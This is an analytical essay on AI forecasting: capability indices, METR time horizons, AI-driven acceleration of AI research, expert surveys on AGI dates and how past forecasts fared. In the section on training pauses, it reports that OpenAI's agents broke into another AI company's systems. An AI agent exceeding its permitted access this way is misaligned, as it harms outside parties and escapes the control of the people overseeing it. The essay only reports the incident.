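This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A scored 90% on an easy test and 40% on a harder one, and model B took only the harder one and scored 70%. If α is 1 for both tests, C − D equals ln(score/(1 − score)). On the harder test that is −0.41 for A and 0.85 for B, so B is about 1.25 units more capable. The equation then predicts that B would score about 97% on the easy test.

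Epoch AI sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so old scores can move by a few points.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. At 8 points a year, the best score would have risen from 130 in June 2024 to 150 in December 2026, but GPT-5 reached 150 sixteen months earlier.

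A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Someone who extended the old trend in mid-2024 would have been roughly right about models without reasoning training but would have underestimated the best models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Two separate straight lines described those three best, which suggests that progress was steady, changed rate, and then became steady again. This is encouraging for forecasts within one of these periods, but forecasters can't tell from it when the period will end. The evidence from before the change is also thin, as Epoch AI cautions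 that its scores for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

*General capability*, a forum post on the difficulty of measuring AI ability, compares ECI to IQ. Nobody knows whether going from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. An acceleration in such units could disappear on a scale with different spacing. This is a sound objection to treating ECI points as amounts of intelligence, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the 2024 bend, because measures in other units bent too.

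### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The two measures show the change at roughly the same time but differ in its size.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them.

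METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

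A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the models with people who are new to a project, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knows the code may finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

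*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated the seven-month doubling time, more exactly 207 days. It said that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that update, notes that the original evidence for a faster trend was only six data points.

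Later estimates of the doubling time are somewhat longer than 89 days. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the results of recent models. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the current doubling time. Dror Poleg, a writer who tracks METR's published fits, lists about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

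### From 16 hours to a working year

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is about seven doublings from 16 hours.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | 2,000-hour horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, in the 2025 paper | 207 days | Early 2030 |
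| Since 2019, later fit | 188 days | October 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | August 2028 |
| Since 2024, January 2026 fit | 89 days | November 2027 |

The same measure therefore gives dates more than two years apart, depending on which past models the analyst includes. Someone who thinks reasoning models began a new trend should leave out the older models. But the new trend has fewer data points, and *AI and Compute* illustrates the risk of fitting a curve to the first years after a trend changes.

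The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the fitted curve falls to 50% beyond the longest tasks, so a few lucky or broken runs can move that point a long way.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that second-hand account is right, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would, at that rate, reach 2,000 hours in about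 May 2028.

Results were different on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reasoning models learn largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. Part of the 2024 bend may therefore be specific to work that is easiest to test.

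Records of real work suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon thus doubled every five months, close to METR's pace, but the October figure is only about a twentieth of a working week. Two points are a poor basis for a curve, and OpenAI's mix of tasks may have changed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at 80% reliability the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

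The dates in the table don't account for uncertainty about which horizon would count as human-level AI. Most jobs aren't made up of self-contained tasks with clear measures of success, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If human-level AI required a horizon of ten years instead of one, it would take another 3.3 doublings. That would add about ten months at 89 days per doubling, or almost two years at 207 days.

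Specialists change their minds about the required horizon. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated programmer from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to such a programmer.

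Forecast dates also depend on the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but some forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last. There is some reason to expect this, since someone who could do a year-long project may well be able to do a two-year one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. A small change in the assumed 10% moves the forecast date a great deal.

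### Whether a new method continues the old curve

The 2024 change supports Alexander's claim that a new method starts close to where the old one was, but not his claim that progress then continues at the same rate. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, a reasoning model, a score of 136.6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older type of model, had scored 130 twelve weeks earlier. At the old rate, the frontier would have gained about 2 points in that time. The extra 5 points or so equal about seven months of progress at that rate, and the uncertainty in o1-mini's score is nearly as large as that gain. Progress sped up by 40% on one measure and 90% on the other, and the growth in training compute had also sped up after 2010.

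There have been much larger jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten events, including the atomic bomb, that represented more than a hundred years of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

Another example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Between 1911 and 1973, the highest temperature at which one worked rose from 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero, or about 0.3 degrees a year. In 1986 physicists found a new family of ceramics that worked at about 35 degrees, and the next year a related compound reached 93. At the old rate, that 58-degree rise would have taken about 190 years. By 1993 the record at ordinary pressure was about 135 degrees, and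 it has risen little since. A forecast that extended the latest trend would have been far too low if made in 1985 and soon far too high if made in 1987.

AI Impacts found many of its cases by looking for sudden progress, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. But they show that a new method can start far above the old one. The 2024 gain, equal to seven months of progress, was tiny by comparison, although a lasting change of pace followed it.

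The transformer would be a better test than reasoning models, since more people count it as a paradigm shift, but neither measure goes back far enough. METR's series starts in 2019 and Epoch AI's in December 2021, and the leading language models were already transformers by 2019. Researchers can instead train the old and new designs today and compare them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the compute that LSTMs and modern transformers need to reach the same performance. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimated the gap at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. Other changes, such as a better procedure for adjusting the weights, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

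Work by Gundlach and colleagues also suggests that a few changes account for most algorithmic progress. Earlier estimates put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. The group could explain 6,930-fold, most of it from the move from LSTMs to transformers. Many of the other improvements they tested on small models added up to less than tenfold. The exact figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from small experiments to the largest training runs.

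When a new method's advantage grows with scale, the trend bends instead of jumping, because companies discover the method's full value only as they train larger models. This supports Patel's point that laboratories need large tests to recognise the next transformer, and weakens Alexander's expectation that a few months of trying alternatives would be enough.

Measured algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute. If a design's efficiency advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a company that increases its training compute fivefold a year would record a 1.6-fold efficiency gain each year without inventing anything. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the gain would fall to 1.3-fold. A forecaster who assumes slower compute growth but leaves algorithmic progress unchanged would therefore predict too early a date for human-level AI.

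Neither bend tests Alexander's claim, which is about what happens after a method stops working. Models without reasoning training were still improving in 2024, and laboratories added the new training to them. Linear programming is closer to his scenario, because it seemed to have reached its limits before it suddenly improved in the 1980s. It supports his view that a stalled field can restart quickly, but not the idea that the old rate of progress will return.

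### When AI speeds up AI research

A trend can also bend because AI systems help build their successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating whether this was already happening, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They had access to internal data, interviews with staff and unreleased models' scores.

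On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR estimated overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

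METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons for thinking the estimate might be too high: the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

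The measured speed-up also depends on which models are included. When METR added other companies' models, it fell to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its fast progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can explain the recent change as a single step at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

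Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal and gives Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster.

The cause of the speed-up matters more to a forecast than its exact size. Suppose AGI were 60 points away on Anthropic's index. It would take four years at 15 points a year and about two at a constant 29. If the pace started at 29 and doubled with every 30 points gained, because AI was helping more, it would take just over one. A one-time improvement in training and the beginning of a feedback loop could look identical in the first year of data, and Globaia notes that METR's report is not yet enough to distinguish them. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating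 AI research right now* that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation, but only if the acceleration compounds.

Forecasters who had modelled this feedback in detail still didn't expect it so soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) translate METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Either METR's estimate is too high or the forecasters' model was wrong about something important, and they hadn't reached a firm conclusion about what the model got wrong.

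### When companies stop training

Companies can also slow a trend on purpose. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into another AI company's systems. In September the Associated Press reported a wider pause in the training of OpenAI's most capable models. That month Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace across the industry.

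A two-week pause is too short to see in the data. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the pause leaves it about 8% shorter than it would have been, well within METR's measurement error. A year's pause would set it back three doublings, or a factor of eight. Some of that loss would be temporary if chip factories kept running and researchers kept improving algorithms, because the next training run would start with more chips and better algorithms.

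Most published dates for AGI don't account for a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, state that their forecasts assume no substantial one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by a certain year without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance of AGI by that year is 38%. Trends in compute or test scores can't be used to estimate the 30%, because it depends on governments, accidents and what rival companies do.

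Delayed releases can also make progress look slower than it is. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. METR's public chart includes only released models. If companies hold back their best models, the curve will flatten even while their internal models keep improving, and an analyst could mistake the flattening for a method reaching its limits.

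## How the predicted date shifts with the question and the respondents

Predicted dates shift when analysts extend a trend from a different starting year, and they shift even more when researchers surveying experts make small changes to the question. In the October 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, only by 2116.

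### Tasks and occupations

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023 predicted that full automation of occupations would come later than HLMI, and a fourth survey found the same. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. The figures for it below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio.

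| Year of answers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads only the words "every task".

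The other difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This probably explains little. A respondent who saw a 20% chance of such a disruption by 2047 would lower a 50% forecast for that year to 40%, which delays the median but is unlikely to delay it by 69 years.

In another case, the date barely changed despite a large difference in definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in 2019 about when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than HLMI, but the 50% date was 2060. Reanalysing the 2016 answers about HLMI by the same method gave 2058. The two groups of respondents answered three years apart, so a change in mood could have hidden a real effect of the definition. Still,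 most respondents probably don't weigh each word of a definition before they give a year.

Grace and colleagues also used a version of Robin Hanson's question, asking respondents how much of the way to human level their own area had come since they started working in it. They then calculated how long the rest would take at that pace. The median was 19 years, far sooner than Hanson's century or more. Asking directly about HLMI gave 24 years, and asking about full automation gave 93.

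### Asking for a year or for a probability

A consistent forecaster gives the same forecast whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance.

The half of the 2023 respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 blends the two, and using one format for everybody would have made it about seven years earlier or ten years later. Respondents who supplied years also gave earlier dates in 2016 and 2022, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that asking for years made the predicted wait 57% shorter.

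Nobody has established which format is closer to what researchers believe. A list of 10, 20 and 50 years may make respondents think that 50 years is a normal time to wait, and asking for the year when the chance reaches 10% may push them to imagine an early success. How the answers are combined matters far less. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' curves, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that describe each curve, and for the 2016 answers the two methods gave dates only three years apart.

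### What moved the survey dates

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Both surveys used the same two question formats, so the format can't explain the change. The 2023 survey drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. The most likely cause is new evidence, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys.

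The same respondents hardly changed their dates for particular achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of the tasks moved later. The researchers may have shortened all their estimated waits by a similar proportion, which would move these dates less than the HLMI date because most of the tasks were only a few years off. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. With the same proportional cut, a task that was six years off in 2022 would have been 3.9 years off in 2023, so its date would have moved about 1.1 years earlier.

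Earlier surveys fit this pattern less well. The dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016, although the date for HLMI was no later in either. In 2019, respondents expected an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 group had said 2059, but the date for human-level AI had not changed. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents, whose date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that shift could be chance, but it is one of the few measurements of how the same researchers' forecasts changed over time, and it went in the opposite direction from the dates for individual achievements.

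The move from 2047 to 2042 is harder to interpret because so much happened after the researchers answered. They took the survey, the newest large one, in December 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length were three months old and GPT-5 and the coding agents of 2026 didn't exist.

### Who answers

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about one in ten. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it sampled.

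Surveying more university researchers could make the predicted dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier companies. The company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for firms that profit from high expectations. Interviews with 25 people can't show whether that access or that financial interest influences their views more.

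Forecasts also vary with where respondents studied. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers whose first degree was from Asia predicted a wait 49% shorter than those whose first degree was from North America. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction in all three of their surveys. The average predicted date could therefore move earlier if a conference attracts more authors who studied in Asia, even if no one changes their mind.

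### Panels and platforms

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions), about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that most panellists would agree by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

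These dates leave out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. If the chance of arrival by 2100 is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% and the unconditional median is later than 2050. So the experts were more cautious than the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, even though the experts answered more than a year later and their definition left out physical work.

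The condition also makes superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than they have. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave AGI a 21% chance by 2050, 50% by 2081 and 75% by 2100. Under the condition that AGI arrives by 2100, the median of that forecast is the year by which they gave it a 37.5% chance, half of 75%. Linear interpolation between the first two figures puts that year around 2068. So the condition accounts for about 13 of the 34 years between 2081 and 2047, and a different definition of AGI may account for some of the remaining 21.

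Questions that depend on the panel's own later opinion are easy to misread. When the institute announced the panel in *Introducing LEAP*, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. A reader objected that the experts had actually estimated what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose it would see no chance of a majority doing so. The institute corrected its report.

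Forecasting platforms avoid this problem by writing down tests. In July 2026 Metaculus's forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Both questions are about when a single system will pass a set of tests, but the second set is harder and includes using a robot to assemble a complicated model car. That requirement and a few others account for the four years between the dates. Many people who quote Metaculus's date for AGI don't say which question they mean.

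Both predicted dates are much earlier than when the questions opened, but they have not moved steadily. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the estimates had fallen from fifty years away to five years from 2025, or about 2030, even on questions that required robotics. If their rounded figure is right for the harder question, its predicted date had moved about two years later by July. The question's rules did not change, so the shift reflects either new evidence or a change in who was forecasting.

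### How one team's date went out and came back

The AI Futures Project publishes its predicted dates often enough for readers to see what changes them. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median was 2028. Many readers took the title as the team's central estimate. The most likely year and the median differ in the same way if someone gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, because 2027 is the most likely year but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2028.

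| Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo) | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo) | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo) | End of 2029 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Fully automated coding (team) | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (team) | 2027 |

The first three rows come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said he changed his forecast in February 2025 mainly because of an argument by two colleagues, who estimated when AI would master a set of benchmarks and then added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He suspected he was more receptive to the argument because the gains from larger training runs seemed to be slowing.

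AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released at the end of 2025, predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared 2027 with the early 2030s, which overstated the change because the team's medians were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. The same article quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, so the change also reflected some new evidence.

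In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported slightly earlier dates and an improved model. Then METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues said they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

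This last move reversed the assumption behind the previous winter's later dates. The team had decided that AI would speed up research only modestly before it could do the whole job, but new evidence in METR's report suggested otherwise. Changes to this one assumption therefore moved the forecast years later and then years earlier. The assumption is still uncertain, since METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

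The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the move but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance. He complains that many people who changed their dates in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their internal progress. His complaint reflects a general rule that a forecaster who expects to give a higher probability next month should give it now. Revisions to a good forecast should therefore go up and down about equally. The AI Futures Project's reversals are compatible with that rule, but moves of several years within twelve months show that its earlier ranges needed to be wide.

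### Whether AGI is an event at all

All these groups assume that AGI will arrive at a particular time. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects on the world, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to act. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which either exploded or didn't and changed the balance of power at once. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, some people called it AGI and others said it was nowhere near. Narayanan and Kapoor think a momentous event would have been more obvious. In their view, AI's effects depend on how quickly organisations learn to use it, a process that takes decades.

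Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, gives another reason to drop the term. He told the Guardian that "AGI" made sense when AI systems played only chess or Go, as reported in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Today's systems are already fairly general, he said, so the term no longer sets them apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about the wider economy, where a hospital or a bank may need years to change how it works, than about AI research, where a laboratory can use an AI researcher the same day it builds one. If AI systems then speed up the development of their successors, crossing a threshold inside one company could have sudden effects even if no one else has adopted the technology. Whether it makes sense to predict a date for AGI therefore depends partly on how strong that feedback is.

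Forecasters can also predict something more specific than AGI. Zvi lists several things people might mean by a timeline, including the time until AI runs AI research without people, until it visibly affects the physical world, and until human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project places the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. This definition is precise enough to argue about, but no company will ever face exactly that choice, and only insiders could guess what it would decide. The Metaculus tests are easy to check, but it is less clear that passing them would matter.

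### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Part of the argument that followed was about one test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of the environments, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March.

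ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each with a different harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and said that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

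Both scores are correct, and which one to use depends on what counts as the system. A customer who buys Astra with OpenAI's memory tools gets the combination that scored 99.9%, and a human player would be allowed a notebook. But comparing Astra with rival models requires giving them all the same tools. Suppose a forecasting platform had asked in March when an AI would first score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3. The question would have resolved on 3 September if its rules specified the harness with OpenAI's memory tools, but would have stayed open if they specified the other harness. Whether a forecast of "by the end of September" was right would have depended on a line in the rules that most readers would have skipped.

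Even a perfect score on either harness wouldn't have settled whether Astra is AGI, because the test covers one kind of learning and most definitions of AGI require competence at nearly all mental work. In the first nine days of October, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Since 52.4% of the respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, at least 18% must have said this while also saying that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The sample is small and may not resemble the field, but those researchers did not take the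 need for a breakthrough to mean that AGI is far away.

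## How short-range AI forecasts have fared

People who forecast AI also predict test results, company revenue and risk ratings a year or two ahead, so others can soon check whether they were right. Their record shows how accurate they are over short periods and in which direction they tend to err. That record is harder to apply to dates decades away.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where several measures of AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared the 421 responses with what happened. AI Digest had recruited most respondents through X and its newsletter, and they weren't typical of the field. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 73% had some experience in AI, mostly five years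 or less.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
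| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On all five tests, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been. It was almost exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, although the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and other models might have scored higher. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. Against the corrected score, the error is about 13 points, twice what it was then.

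Percentage points measure these errors poorly because they are harder to gain near the top of a test. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses an S-shaped curve on which a model's position is ln(score/(1 − score)). By that measure, Cybench scores rose 2.1 units, nearly twice the 1.1 that respondents expected, while SWE-bench scores rose 0.5 units, about half of the expected 1.1.

Faults in SWE-bench may explain part of that shortfall. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all the others, and hadn't seen the answers in training, would score about 84%, which is below the median respondent's prediction of 88%.

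Respondents predicted only about half the revenue that the companies reached. The form gave them an outdated starting figure, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by December 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected the public to worry about technology far more than it did, and a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate on that question.

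AI Digest also asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have scored. OpenAI sets the ratings itself, so respondents had to predict the company's conduct as well as its models' abilities.

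### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts' forecasts were better but still too slow, and company leaders' were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who hears a leader say "six months" should expect six to 18 months.

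In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of forecasters and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were earning at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Todd counts three of his own five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow.

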